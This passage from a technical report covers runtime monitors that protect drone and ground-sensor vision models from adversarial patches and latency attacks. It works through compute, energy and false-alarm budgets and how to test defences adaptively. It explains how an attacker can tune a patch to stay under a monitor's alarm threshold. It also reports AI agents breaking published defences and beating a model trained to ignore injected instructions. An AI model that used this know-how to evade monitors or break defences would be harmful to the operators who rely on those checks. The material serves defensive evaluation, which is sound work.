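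Besides position data, the model and its fallback may share a battery, processor, clock or camera. The same patch may also fool a smaller backup detector trained on the same images. For each response, an engineer can list everything it needs to work and cross out whatever the suspected attack could have affected. If "hover" needs GPS and the alarm concerns GPS, the drone needs another response. For the Melbourne drones, the list would also have included solid ground below.

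## Fitting the checks into limits on time, energy and false alarms

Every check uses the vehicle's time and energy, and false alarms interrupt its mission, so an engineer has to plan all the checks together. The example below uses the scouting drone from the threat table, with assumed timings. Its camera runs at 30 frames a second. The detector takes 20 milliseconds per frame, a quick check takes 2 and a thorough check takes 25. These times include loading and resizing the image and apply to the power mode the drone will fly in.

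### The time budget

At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33.3 milliseconds. Running the detector and both checks on every frame would take 47 milliseconds, which is too long. The drone can use staged checking instead, running the cheap check on every frame and the thorough check only on frames that the cheap one flags. If $p$ is the share of frames flagged, the average and worst-case times per frame are

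$$T_{\text{avg}} = T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{cheap}} + p\,T_{\text{thorough}}$$

$$T_{\text{worst}} = T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{cheap}} + T_{\text{thorough}}$$

With 1% of frames flagged, the average processing time is 22.25 milliseconds per frame. A flagged frame overruns by 13.7 milliseconds, but each normal frame leaves 11.3 to spare, so the drone catches up within two normal frames. It can keep up with the camera as long as fewer than 45% of frames are flagged (the 11.3 milliseconds to spare divided by the 25 extra that a flagged frame takes).

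An enemy who can get every frame flagged, perhaps with a few suspicious-looking boards, raises the processing time per frame to 47 milliseconds and cuts the rate to about 21 frames a second. If the software also queues every frame, it falls steadily further behind. After ten seconds it is working on images that are 2.9 seconds old, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second has moved 44 metres since the camera took them. Discarding old frames prevents the backlog, but the frame rate remains lower.

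A thorough check that fits the time limit on average can still be far too slow under attack. Suppose the check were Chattopadhyay and colleagues' patch filter, which took 0.78 seconds on a Jetson Orin. With 1% of frames flagged, the average would be 29.8 milliseconds per frame, which appears to fit. With every frame flagged, the drone would process about 1.2 frames a second. Planning has to use the worst case because the enemy can choose $p$, the fraction of frames flagged.

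*AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attacker can gain by targeting the path through a system that takes the most computation. In its traffic-monitoring example, reading a number plate takes about 32 times as much computation as recognising a person. Altered images aimed at the number-plate reader multiplied the total computation by 1,254, while images aimed at the person recogniser multiplied it by 41. In a more realistic version of the system, limits on the queues between models kept the speed up only by discarding 96.7% of detections. The attack edited pixels directly, and the basic versions of the systems used untrained models, so the exact multipliers don't reliably predict the effect on a fielded drone. The scouting drone's worst case is only about twice its average because the thorough check runs once per frame. If it ran once per detected box, ten phantom boxes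 would add 250 milliseconds.

A safer design runs the thorough check on at most one in every three frames. Three frames leave 34 milliseconds to spare, which is enough for one thorough check, so the drone keeps up with the camera even when every frame is flagged. In that case, two-thirds of the frames get no thorough check, and the drone should treat them as suspicious, using the graded responses from the previous section.

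### What staged checking saves and misses

Hossen, Mistry and Kamal (2026), in *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, tested a two-stage check on a Jetson Nano, though for faults in fabric rather than attacks. A small network screened every image and passed the ones it flagged to YOLOv5n. It flagged all 20 faulty samples, but also 113 of the 229 good ones. As a result, YOLOv5n had to examine 53% of the images, and 85% of those were false alarms.

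The staged system processed 13.45 images a second, compared with 9.86 when YOLO ran on every image in turn. But 91% of the improvement came from loading the next image while the networks were working. Staging reduced the inference time by only 5%. The screen took 22.7 milliseconds per image, almost half of YOLO's 47.8, so staging could at best have roughly halved the inference time. Loading and other work took 53.6 milliseconds per image, more than YOLO did. An engineer should therefore time the whole process before and after adding a staged check, and change nothing else between the two measurements.

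Staging also creates a security weakness. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a radio-jamming detector in which a trigger small enough for a microcontroller sends suspicious signals to a larger classifier. The paper argues that an attacker must evade both stages at once. That seems too optimistic, because a signal the trigger labels harmless never reaches the classifier, so an attacker only has to get past the weaker stage. If a lightweight check catches 90% of attacks and a thorough check catches 95% of those it receives, together they catch about 86%. Running the thorough check on a few randomly chosen frames that the lightweight check cleared gives the drone another chance to catch missed attacks.

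The detector and its checks share limited processing time, so it makes sense to tune them together. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) did this in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* for a vision model that triggers a car's brakes and a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images. Giving the monitor more time can make it more accurate but leaves less time for the model. They chose the settings for both that gave the lowest risk, meaning the likelihood of a failure combined with its severity, and cut the risk by 42.3% with the same use of hardware.

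### The energy budget on a drone

A computer that draws 15 W for a 20-minute flight uses 5 watt-hours (Wh). It uses less if it is idle between frames:

$$E = t\left(P_{\text{idle}} + u\,(P_{\text{busy}} - P_{\text{idle}})\right)$$

Here $t$ is the flight time and $u$ is the share of that time the computer is busy. In the table, we assume the board draws 7 W when idle and 15 W when busy.

| | Time busy | Average power | Energy in 20 minutes |
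|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 60% | 11.8 W | 3.9 Wh |
| Staged checks, 1% of frames flagged | 67% | 12.3 W | 4.1 Wh |
| Staged checks, every frame flagged, no limit | 100% | 15.0 W | 5.0 Wh |

Even in the worst case, security checks shorten a hovering drone's flight only slightly, because the rotors use most of the power. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) combines power readings from a 3DR Solo quadcopter in flight with a model of a DJI quadcopter. It puts the computer's share of total power at 3% for a 15 W Jetson TX2 and 24% for a 165 W desktop processor. In the model, the rotors draw 527 W when the drone carries the TX2. If the checks raised the TX2's power by 10%, or 1.5 W, a 20-minute flight would be about three seconds shorter.

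Very small drones carry far less energy. *Roofline Model for UAVs* (2022) gives a battery capacity of 3,830 milliamp-hours for a typical mini-drone and 240 for a nano-drone. At 3.7 volts, the nano-drone's battery holds about 0.9 Wh, less than a fifth of what the scouting drone's computer alone could use in 20 minutes.

Checks can use much more energy by slowing a drone's flight than by running on its computer. In a simulated test in *The Role of Compute*, a drone could fly at 5 metres a second when it worked out its position eight times a second, but at only 1 metre a second when it did so once a second. Flying faster shortened the flight time and cut total energy use from 76.9 to 21.1 kilojoules. *MAVBench* (2019) reports a similar saving from a fivefold increase in processing speed.

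The patch filter has the opposite effect. The previous section showed that waiting 0.78 seconds for it, instead of 0.1, lowers a drone's safe speed near obstacles from 13.7 to 10.8 metres a second. At the lower speed, a 10-kilometre route would take over three minutes longer. The rotors and computer together draw about 540 W, so the extra flight time would use almost 30 Wh, several times what the computer uses over the whole route.

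### Heat and weight

A more powerful computer also needs a larger heat sink, and the drone has to lift both. The model in *The Role of Compute* adds 0.22 W of rotor power for every gram of payload. The last column of the table applies this figure to the masses given in the paper.

| Computer | Power rating | Board | Heat sink | Rotor power to carry both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 | 15 W | 85 g | 59 g | 32 W |
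| Jetson Xavier | 30 W | 280 g | 100 g (estimated) | 84 W |
| Intel i7 | 88 W | 483 g | 285 g | 169 W |
| Intel i9 | 165 W | 506 g | 603 g | 244 W |

The drone therefore uses about twice as much power to carry the TX2 as to run it. A separate 50-gram monitor board would take about 11 W to lift and would shorten a 20-minute flight by about 24 seconds, even if its chip used almost no electricity. A heavier computer also makes the drone less agile. In the model, the heaviest computer reduces the drone's maximum acceleration from 9.8 to 2.3 metres per second squared, which greatly increases its stopping distance.

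Cooling has to handle the worst case too. If an engineer sizes the heat sink for the 12.3 W average and an enemy keeps the board at 15 W, the processor may overheat and slow down, causing missed deadlines. The heat sinks in the table weigh between 3 and 4 grams per watt, so cooling for the extra 2.7 W would add only about 10 grams, which would take about 2 W to lift.

### The energy budget on a ground sensor

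A ground sensor has no rotors, so its computer may use most of the battery. Suppose a sensor has a 50 Wh battery and draws 0.1 W while watching a track continuously, and computing accounts for 0.08 W of that. The battery lasts 500 hours, just under three weeks. If computing drew 10% more power, the battery would run out about a day and a half sooner.

The ground sensor uses most of this energy watching an empty track. Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, in *Research Challenges for Combined Autonomy, AI, and Real-Time Assurance*, suggest using simple sensors for the common case and starting larger models only when needed, for example after a motion detector triggers. Suppose the ground sensor draws 0.01 W while asleep and 0.1 W for two seconds after each of 500 vehicles a day. It would then use about 0.27 Wh a day, and the battery would last around 190 days. Doubling the time awake to run a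 thorough check on every vehicle would add only about 10% to its daily energy use.

But an enemy can keep waking the sensor, for instance by hanging a strip of cloth where it moves in the wind. In the worst case, the sensor never sleeps and the battery runs out after three weeks. Capping wake-ups at 100 an hour would limit consumption to about 0.36 Wh a day and guarantee more than four months of operation. The enemy could then trigger all 100 and drive past unseen, so the sensor should report whenever it reaches the cap.

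Published measurements are of little use for this budget. Li and colleagues give an example of a wildlife camera system in which an attack raised the energy per image from 0.04 to 1,720 joules and the time to 8.8 seconds. That is an average of about 195 W, so the figures must come from a much larger computer than any hidden sensor could carry.

### The false-alarm budget

Bouhlal and Brust's image detector for FGSM flagged 14 of 3,000 clean images. In a 20-minute flight at 30 frames a second, the drone processes 36,000 frames, so the same rate would produce an average of 168 false alarms. Fourteen events are too few to give a precise rate, so the true average could plausibly be between about 90 and 280.

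If attacks were rare, almost every alarm would be false. Suppose one flight in 50 passes a patched truck that stays in view for three seconds, and the detector flags all 90 frames. Over the 50 flights, the detector would also raise about 8,400 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine, and an operator would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

The same detector could still be useful as a quick first check, with the thorough check run only on the frames it flags. Running the thorough check on 168 flagged frames takes only 4.2 seconds of computing, spread over the flight. If it wrongly confirmed 5% of them, about eight false alarms would remain. That estimate assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but the same patterned roof may confuse both.

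### Requiring several flagged frames

A drone can reduce false alarms further by waiting for several flagged frames in a row. How much this helps depends on $q$, the chance that a wrongly flagged frame is followed by another. With $N$ wrongly flagged frames in a flight, the expected number of runs of at least $k$ frames is

$$A_k = N(1 - q)\,q^{k-1}$$

If errors were independent, $q$ would equal the false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a roof that triggers the monitor in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. The last column of the table assumes this happens 90% of the time.

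| Flagged frames required in a row | Delay after the first flagged frame | False alarms per flight, independent errors | False alarms per flight, $q$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 167 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.03 s | 0.8 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.07 s | 0.004 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.3 s | Practically none | 6.5 |
| 30 | 1 s | Practically none | 0.8 |

If false flags were independent from frame to frame, a rule requiring three flagged frames in a row would raise fewer than one false alarm per 270 flights. With the assumed correlation, it would raise about 14 per flight. Bouhlal and Brust tested separate still images, so their results provide no estimate of $q$. To measure it, an engineer needs to count both single flagged frames and runs of them in video from ordinary flights over several kinds of terrain.

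Requiring an unbroken run also makes attacks easier to miss. If the monitor catches 95% of attacked frames and its misses are independent, it has only a 21% chance of flagging all 30 frames in a particular run. Requiring, for example, only 20 flagged frames out of 30 would allow for these misses but produce more false alarms than the table shows.

Spacing the frames out helps only if the view changes. A drone flying at 15 metres a second moves 7.5 metres in half a second. If the drone is 80 metres up, this changes its angle to a truck below by only about 5 degrees. A view from another height or direction is better evidence, but it takes several seconds to get.

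### Random checks

The drone could run the thorough check on randomly chosen frames instead of on those that look suspicious. Checking one frame in ten adds an average of 2.5 milliseconds per frame, and an attacker cannot increase this by making frames look suspicious. If a patch stays in view for 90 frames, the chance that the drone checks none of them is less than 1 in 10,000 ($0.9^{90}$). The thorough check might still fail to recognise the patch, and an attack lasting a single frame has a 90% chance of going unchecked.

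In *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, Hasan and Mohan (2023) protected commands sent to motors by checking a random selection of them. Their test rover, a small ground vehicle, sent four commands in every 200-millisecond cycle. Checking all four inside the processor's trusted environment took 261 milliseconds, so the rover would have missed its deadline. Checking two, chosen at random, fitted within the cycle. The method uses game theory to set each command's chance of being checked, so that it can check the most critical commands more often without becoming predictable.

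Most of the overhead comes from switching into the trusted environment. Each switch took about 66 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi running Linux and about 2 milliseconds on a simulated Cortex-M33 microcontroller. Overhead measured on one computer can therefore be a very poor estimate of the overhead on another.

Across four systems, including the rover and a quadcopter flight controller, random checks used 30% to 47% less processor time than checking every command, but still 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as running without checks. The average delay in catching an attack was one to three cycles, and the 99th percentile was three to twelve.

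That delay may be acceptable for a slow rover but is dangerous for an aircraft. The flight controller ran five cycles a second, and its 99th-percentile delay was eight cycles, or 1.6 seconds. A quadcopter in free fall drops more than 12 metres in that time. Commands that can immediately cause a crash need a check every time, even if this means a simpler check or a faster processor. The random choices also need to be hard to predict. Hasan and Mohan used a standard software generator and note that a hardware generator would be more secure.

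### Checks before important decisions

A drone could instead save the thorough check for moments when an error would matter most, such as just before it reports a tank. If it reports 40 vehicles per flight and checks three frames for each, the checks take three seconds of computing. The drone can also wait for the result without delaying any other frame.

This approach can catch a decoy or a wrong label, but not a patch that hides a truck completely, because the drone never detects the truck and so makes no report and never runs the check. An enemy can also increase the workload by putting out many decoys.

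Abdelzaher and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that software has to process an image to learn which parts should get priority. They suggest using another sensor as a guide, such as a rangefinder that detects nearby obstacles. They also warn that an attacker may be able to manipulate this kind of adaptive scheduling. If rangefinder readings determine which parts of the image get a thorough check, an enemy will try to keep the patch out of those parts.

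### Running checks in spare time

A computer can also give security tasks the lowest priority, so that they run only when nothing more urgent is waiting. To find out whether there is enough spare time, an engineer can add up the share of a processor core that each task needs:

$$U = \sum_i \frac{C_i}{T_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the longest time task $i$ takes, and $T_i$ is the time from the start of one run to the start of the next. If $U$ is greater than the number of cores, the tasks can't all meet their deadlines. A smaller $U$ doesn't guarantee that they can, because tasks may still delay one another.

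Hasan, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Period Adaptation for Continuous Security Monitoring in Multicore Real-Time Systems*, tested this on a rover with two active cores. Navigation took 240 milliseconds out of every 500, and the camera task took 1,120 out of every 5,000, so together they used 0.70 of a core. The researchers added one program that checks stored files for tampering and another that looks for malicious additions to the operating system. The file check took 5.3 seconds and had to run at least once every 10 seconds. The two checks raised the total to 1.26 of the two available cores.

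An earlier scheme tied each security task to one core. When the security tasks on a rover could instead move to any free core, they detected intrusions 19% sooner on average. The processor switched between tasks 1.75 times as often, but the rover's own tasks still took priority and met their deadlines.

A latency attack can use up the processing time in every frame, leaving none for a low-priority monitor when the vehicle most needs it. *A Design-Space Exploration for Allocating Security Tasks in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2017) notes that an attacker may cause harm undetected if the gap between checks is too long. One remedy is to raise the priority of the checks when necessary. *Contego* (2017) has a passive mode, in which security tasks run only in spare time, and an active mode, in which they can run ahead of less critical tasks.

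Another option is to let ordinary tasks miss a few deadlines. A drone's steering, for example, might remain stable if it misses no more than two deadlines in any 20 cycles. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) uses this tolerance to respond when a task behaves suspiciously. The scheduler clears the task's data, restarts the task or does both, depending on what fits in the schedule. In simulated workloads that kept the processor 80% busy, the feasibility overhead, roughly the share of cases in which the response did not fit, was 0.06%, compared with 29% when no task could miss a deadline.

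Those figures assume that a separate detector recognises every attack correctly. If incidents come too often for any response to fit, the scheduler only alerts an administrator, who can't help a jammed drone. The scouting drone's tolerance for missed deadlines also limits how often it can run thorough checks. Each check makes the next frame about 2 milliseconds late, so a limit of two late frames in 20 would allow about three checks a second, although the time budget permits ten.

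### A separate monitor chip

A second chip can run the checks without using the main processor's time, and an attack that overloads the main processor does not slow the checks down. Paul and Zuzak's power-based detector, for example, can run on one. On a drone, the main drawback is probably the weight of the extra board. On the ground sensor, a chip that draws another 0.1 W continuously would halve the battery life. A second chip would save energy there only if it used much less power than the main processor and allowed that processor to sleep.

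The table compares the options for the scouting drone, which has a detector that takes 20 milliseconds and a thorough check that takes 25.

| When the thorough check runs | Normal cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On every frame | 45 ms per frame, or about 22 frames a second | Too slow for 30 frames a second |
| When a cheap check flags the frame | 2.25 ms per frame | Misses whatever the cheap check misses |
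| On one random frame in ten | 2.5 ms per frame | Usually misses very short attacks |
| Before important decisions | About 3 s per flight | Misses hidden targets |
| In spare time | No delay to urgent tasks | Can stop when the processor is busy |
| On a separate chip | No time on the main processor | Adds weight and power use |

### Combining the checks

How often to run a check depends on how long an attack lasts and how quickly it can do harm. A corrupted weight stays corrupted until someone repairs it, so an occasional scan will find it. A patch usually stays in view for seconds, which suits staged or random checks. A motor command that could cause an immediate crash needs a check that is always on.

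The scouting drone can combine several of these methods. The table shows how the drone might use each second if its steering can tolerate the slightly late frames. In this plan, it runs at most ten thorough checks a second and reserves one of them for a random frame.

| Work | Normal second | Second with every frame flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on 30 frames | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Cheap check on 30 frames | 60 ms | 60 ms |
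| Thorough check on flagged frames | 7.5 ms on average | 225 ms |
| Thorough check on one random frame | 25 ms | 25 ms |
| Time left for scanning the model's weights | 307.5 ms | 90 ms |

If the processor can hash 40 MB a second when it does nothing else, scanning an 8 MB model takes about 0.7 seconds of flight in normal conditions and 2.2 seconds during an attack, when the scan gets only 90 milliseconds of each second. Those 90 milliseconds should be guaranteed, so that a flood of suspicious frames can't stop the scan. They are also the only reserve in the worst case, and the detector would use all of it if it took 23 milliseconds per frame instead of 20. An engineer therefore has to build this budget from the longest times measured on a hot board, not the averages.

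## Testing the complete defence

The scouting drone now carries a detector, two checks, a tracker, a weight scan and a set of graded responses. The combination can fail even if each part passes its own test, for instance if an alarm arrives after the tracker has dropped the truck. An assessor therefore has to attack the assembled system. It helps to add one complication at a time, from the bare model to a whole mission, so that the cause of any change in the results is clear.

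### Start with the monitors off

Testers need to know how well an attack works on the undefended system before they can credit a defence with stopping it. In results published for Armory, a software platform that runs standard attacks on models and defences, a patch lowered an undefended detector's mean average precision from 0.76 to 0.68 on a set of 31 images. With a defence switched on, the detector scored slightly lower both on clean images (0.72) and with the patch (0.66). The attack was weak, but a tester who saw only the 0.66 might conclude that the defence had mostly worked. With so few images, the small difference between the two scores under attack could also be chance.

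It also matters which attacks the monitor catches. Suppose testers try 200 altered images and 100 of them fool the detector. The monitor flags 90 of the images that failed and 40 of those that succeeded. The monitor's detection rate is 130 out of 200, or 65%, but it missed 60 successful attacks. The most useful figure is the share of all attempts that fool the detector without being flagged. Here it is 30%, compared with 50% for the undefended system.

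### Use the board and the model that will fly

Rounding a model's numbers to 8 bits, converting it with NVIDIA's software, or shrinking the camera image by a different method can each change the model's outputs. Testers should repeat the attacks on the vehicle's computer, in the power mode used in flight, with the exact model file it will carry. They should feed in the images where camera frames normally enter, so that the resizing, checks, tracker and alarm rule all run.

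The deployed model file usually can't supply gradients, so testers can design the attack on a full-precision copy on a workstation and then feed the attack images to the board. They should first run about 1,000 clean frames through both. If the copy and the board often disagree, the attack is designed for the wrong model, and its failure on the board is only weak evidence that the defence works.

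Testers can then refine the images using only the board's outputs. At 20 milliseconds per inference, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes 200 seconds per image, or about five and a half hours for 100 images. A test team has ample time for that, and so does an enemy with a captured drone.

### Attack the model and the monitor together

In adaptive testing, the tester reads the defence's code and thresholds first and designs the attack around them. A common way to do this is to give the search both aims at once:

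$$\max_{\delta} \; L\left(F(x+\delta), y\right) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; S(x+\delta) - \tau\right)$$

The first term is the model's loss, which the attacker wants to raise. $S$ is the monitor's score, $\tau$ is its alarm threshold, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises a score above that threshold. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 5. One patch produces a loss of 2.0 and a monitor score of 0.9, so its total is 2.0 − 5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.5. Another produces a loss of 1.5 and a score of 0.55, which is below the threshold, so its total is 1.5. The search selects the second patch, which a standard attack would discard.

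Many defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The tester usually runs the real step when computing the output, but treats the step as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. If the toy detector from earlier sections rounds its score to the nearest 0.1, this substitution recovers the right direction for every pixel. If a defence makes random choices, the tester averages the gradient over many of them.

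Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that this repair is often the hardest part of an attack, and that masked gradients are one of the most common reasons why papers wrongly claim a defence is robust. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* give no defended results for one patch attack because the software's JPEG defence was not fully differentiable. A similar gap in a supplier's report means only that nobody tested the defence against that attack.

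The attack also has to target the rule that triggers a response. If the drone reacts only when the monitor flags 20 frames out of 30, an attacker can let 19 be flagged without causing a reaction. A second adaptive attack should instead try to set off as many alarms as possible.

### Why a fixed set of attacks proves little

A defence tuned to known attacks may recognise only those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested Meta-SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in its input. The model let through only 2% of attacks on a fixed test set, but the paper's adaptive attacks consistently got past it. To explain this, the paper cites earlier work on vision models, where training on attacks computed in advance also failed quickly. Computing new attacks throughout training gave real protection, but only against the kinds of attack included.

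Even when a model is tested against many attacks, its average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy against the most damaging one. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Each model's worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing. An enemy needs only one attack that works, so the assessor should report the worst result for each type of attacker alongside the average.

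Repeating the same test more times doesn't solve the problem. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the standard statistical upper limit on the success rate is about 1%, but that limit applies only to attacks from the same source, and an enemy can invent other kinds. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) studies what testing before deployment can guarantee when the attacker observes the certification. An enemy who captures a certified drone is in a similar position. A certificate should therefore state which attackers it covers, and lapse when a vehicle goes missing.

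### Signs of a misleading result

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is poor. The patterns in the table usually indicate a poor attack. They apply to attacks run directly on the defended system. Small differences may be due to chance.

| Result | Why it is suspicious | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM succeeds more often than PGD | PGD takes several steps within the same limit, so it should do at least as well | Smaller steps and several random starting points |
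| An attacker who sees only labels beats one with full access | Extra knowledge can't make an attack harder, so something is probably masking the gradients | Replace the steps that hide gradients |
| Success stays low however large the allowed change | With no limit, the attacker could replace the truck with a picture of an empty road | Remove the limit and check that success reaches 100% |
| Success is still rising when the search ends | The search stopped too early | Add steps until the result levels off |
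| The attack also fails on the undefended system | The result contains no information about the defence | Build a stronger attack first |

Huckelberry and colleagues' 8-bit model is an example of gradient masking, since attackers who saw only its labels did far more damage than those who saw its confidence scores.

### Test outdoors

Outdoor tests also need an undefended run. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) found that printed patches were far harder to make work in a desert scene viewed from above than under easier conditions. If a patch can't fool the undefended detector from 80 metres, its failure at that distance with a monitor running isn't evidence that the monitor works.

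The test should use the detector trained for the mission. For example, *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies patches on physical signs with a detector trained on a custom dataset for self-driving vehicles. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for evaluating patches and the factors that affect their success. For the scouting drone, those factors include height, viewing angle, light and the size of the patch.

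Four heights, three angles, two kinds of light, and a choice between an optimised patch and a plain board of the same size make 48 combinations, which would take 240 passes at five passes each. Recording the video saves some flying, because testers can run the same footage with the monitor on and off. But footage can't show how the drone's own reaction changes what its camera sees, so testers have to fly some passes live.

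Each pass should count as one trial, however many frames it contains, because neighbouring frames show almost the same view. If the defence holds in all five passes for one combination, its true failure rate there could still plausibly be as high as 45%. After 60 passes without a failure, that limit is about 5%. It makes sense to run most of the repeat passes under the conditions where the patch is most effective.

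### Measure the computer during the attack

A security test that records only accuracy can miss that a vehicle is processing images more slowly than its camera captures them. In another of Armory's tests, an attack raised the average number of false detections on the undefended detector from 1 to 22.55 per image. The defence cut that to 13.7 and raised average precision under attack from 0.50 to 0.57. The remaining false detections could still slow the tracker and any check that runs on every detection. The published results, from 20 images, do not include running times.

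The board should run for at least the length of a mission, starting warm, in the hottest weather the vehicle will face. Testers can play it three kinds of video: an ordinary flight, a latency attack, and scenes that make the lightweight check flag every frame. During each, they record the time per frame, the number of boxes and tracks, the power draw, the temperature and the processor's clock speed. A falling clock speed shows that the board is slowing down to limit heat.

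Averages and percentiles hide long runs of late frames. If 1% of the 36,000 frames in a 20-minute flight are late, those 360 frames may do no harm when scattered through the flight, but they leave the drone without up-to-date detections for 12 seconds if they are consecutive. The report should include the longest run of late frames and whether the weight scan kept its guaranteed share of time.

### Measure the mission

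The final test is whether the vehicle still did its job. Suppose a road has ten trucks, and four carry patches that hide them from the detector. The table gives invented results for three versions of the drone, the last two of which have the same monitor.

| Version | Trucks reported without an attack | Trucks reported under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 9 | 5 |
| Monitor, return home at the first alarm | 9 | 2 |
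| Monitor, save pictures and continue | 9 | 8, including 3 as unidentified pictures |

Both monitors detect the same patches, so they would score equally on a test of detector accuracy. Only the mission results show that one monitor's response leaves the drone less useful than it would be with no monitor. Testers should repeat some missions with the radio link cut, and with the fallback's own sensors under attack. They should also run missions without any attack and count how many are spoiled by false alarms.

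### AI agents that break defences

Adaptive testing takes expertise, which used to limit both assessors and enemies. AutoAdvExBench measures how much of the work AI agents can do. Each agent gets a defence's code and must alter images so that the defended model's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises.

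Carlini and colleagues had the agents follow a human expert's procedure. An agent first gets the defended model to run on an image, then makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and finally extends that to a PGD-style attack. In the early 2025 version, the best agent on real code got 31 of the 51 defences to run and 22 to give gradients. It managed FGSM on 13 and broke 11, about 21% of the total. More defences dropped out at the first stage than at any other. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Old code can hinder an attacker, but these failures aren't evidence that the defences are strong.

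By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had reported that their agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. No later score on this benchmark seems to be public, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the safest assumption is that they can now break at least 37% of the real defences.

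In the early 2025 version, each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees, so even the most expensive agent could try all 75 defences for about $280, plus 1 to 2.5 days on a machine with a single GPU. The cheapest agent broke roughly one real defence in eight, or about $4 per success if all its attempts cost the same.

Agents can now invent attack methods as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents read a library of more than 30 published attacks on language models, wrote new ones, tested them and repeated the process. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. Another new method succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method, even though the agents had developed the new one on unrelated models. Most of the improvement came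 from recombining and tuning known ideas, and agents did much worse without the library. A similar approach may well work on detectors, because image attacks also have a large published literature, but *Claudini* did not test any detectors.

Ordinary software faces the same trend. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can turn software flaws into complete chains of attack, a sharp improvement over earlier models. That affects how hard it is to break into a drone's computer, and an attacker who gets in may not need an adversarial image.

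An enemy still has to obtain the model, print the board and place it where the drone will fly. But agents reduce the effort of working out the attack, and that effort was the main protection an unusual or secret defence offered. Agents also help the defender, because a supplier can run them against its own monitor after every update. *Claudini* argues that this should be the minimum test of any defence, which seems reasonable for a military system given what the test costs. But an agent that fails may have been unable to run the code, so any report of a failure should include how far the agent got.

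### From Armory to a test range

DARPA built Armory, a platform for testing defences, under its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which passed its tools to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024. Different teams can use such a platform to run the same attack on the same images, which makes comparisons repeatable. However, simulated scenes leave out the vehicle's computer board and the weather, and a defence that withstands a standard set of attacks may still fail against others.

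The US Navy has tested AI systems outdoors at the Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event (RAITE), where red teams attack systems that blue teams operate, and purple teams observe both and collect data. *NSWC Crane hosts first Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event* (Gray, 2023) describes a four-day event in September 2023 at Muscatatuck, a training centre in Indiana. Nearly 50 people took part, with blue teams tracking intruders on camera. Red teams could see how an attack had gone, create a new one and use it during the same event, a simple form of adaptive testing. One organiser noted that many weaknesses stay hidden until deployment because developers test a system under their own assumptions.

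Gray's *NSWC Crane looks to expand its AI efforts through annual RAITE event* (2024) reports that the 2024 event added radar and other sensors, air, land and water vehicles, and attacks on infrastructure. The plan for 2025 came closer to testing a runtime monitor. NSWC Crane's *Special Notice/Request for Information* (2025) set out six scenarios for five days of testing, tentatively in New Mexico in late October. In one, the blue team tracks drones or ground vehicles with a camera and radar, and must recognise when it is under attack, identify the affected sensor and alert a person. Teams could not process data afterwards, so a monitor had to work in real time.

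Most scenarios allowed only attacks whose effects the red team could reverse, and many limited what it knew about the blue team's system. Those rules make sense for a shared range, but they do not cover an enemy who has captured a vehicle. The Navy's accounts of the 2023 and 2024 events include no detection rates, false-alarm rates or timings, and no measured results from the 2025 event appear to be public.

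### SABER

DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team that combines physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic attacks. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out two nine-month exercises, the first targeting a self-driving ground vehicle and the second a drone with rotors. Each includes four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected sensors, data links and the rest of the system.

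DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives more of the rules. Each experiment lasts at least seven days. The red team has to deal with several sensors at once, and its access varies between tests, from white-box to almost none. An attack that harms the operation counts even if the AI's output stays technically correct, so many latency attacks would count. DARPA told bidders to expect a small model on a GPU aboard the drone, much like the systems in this field's Jetson experiments.

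SABER measures damage at the level of the mission. For the ground vehicle, the measure is average speed. For the drone, it is success in a scouting or strike mission. Bastian combines the damage with the effort it took:

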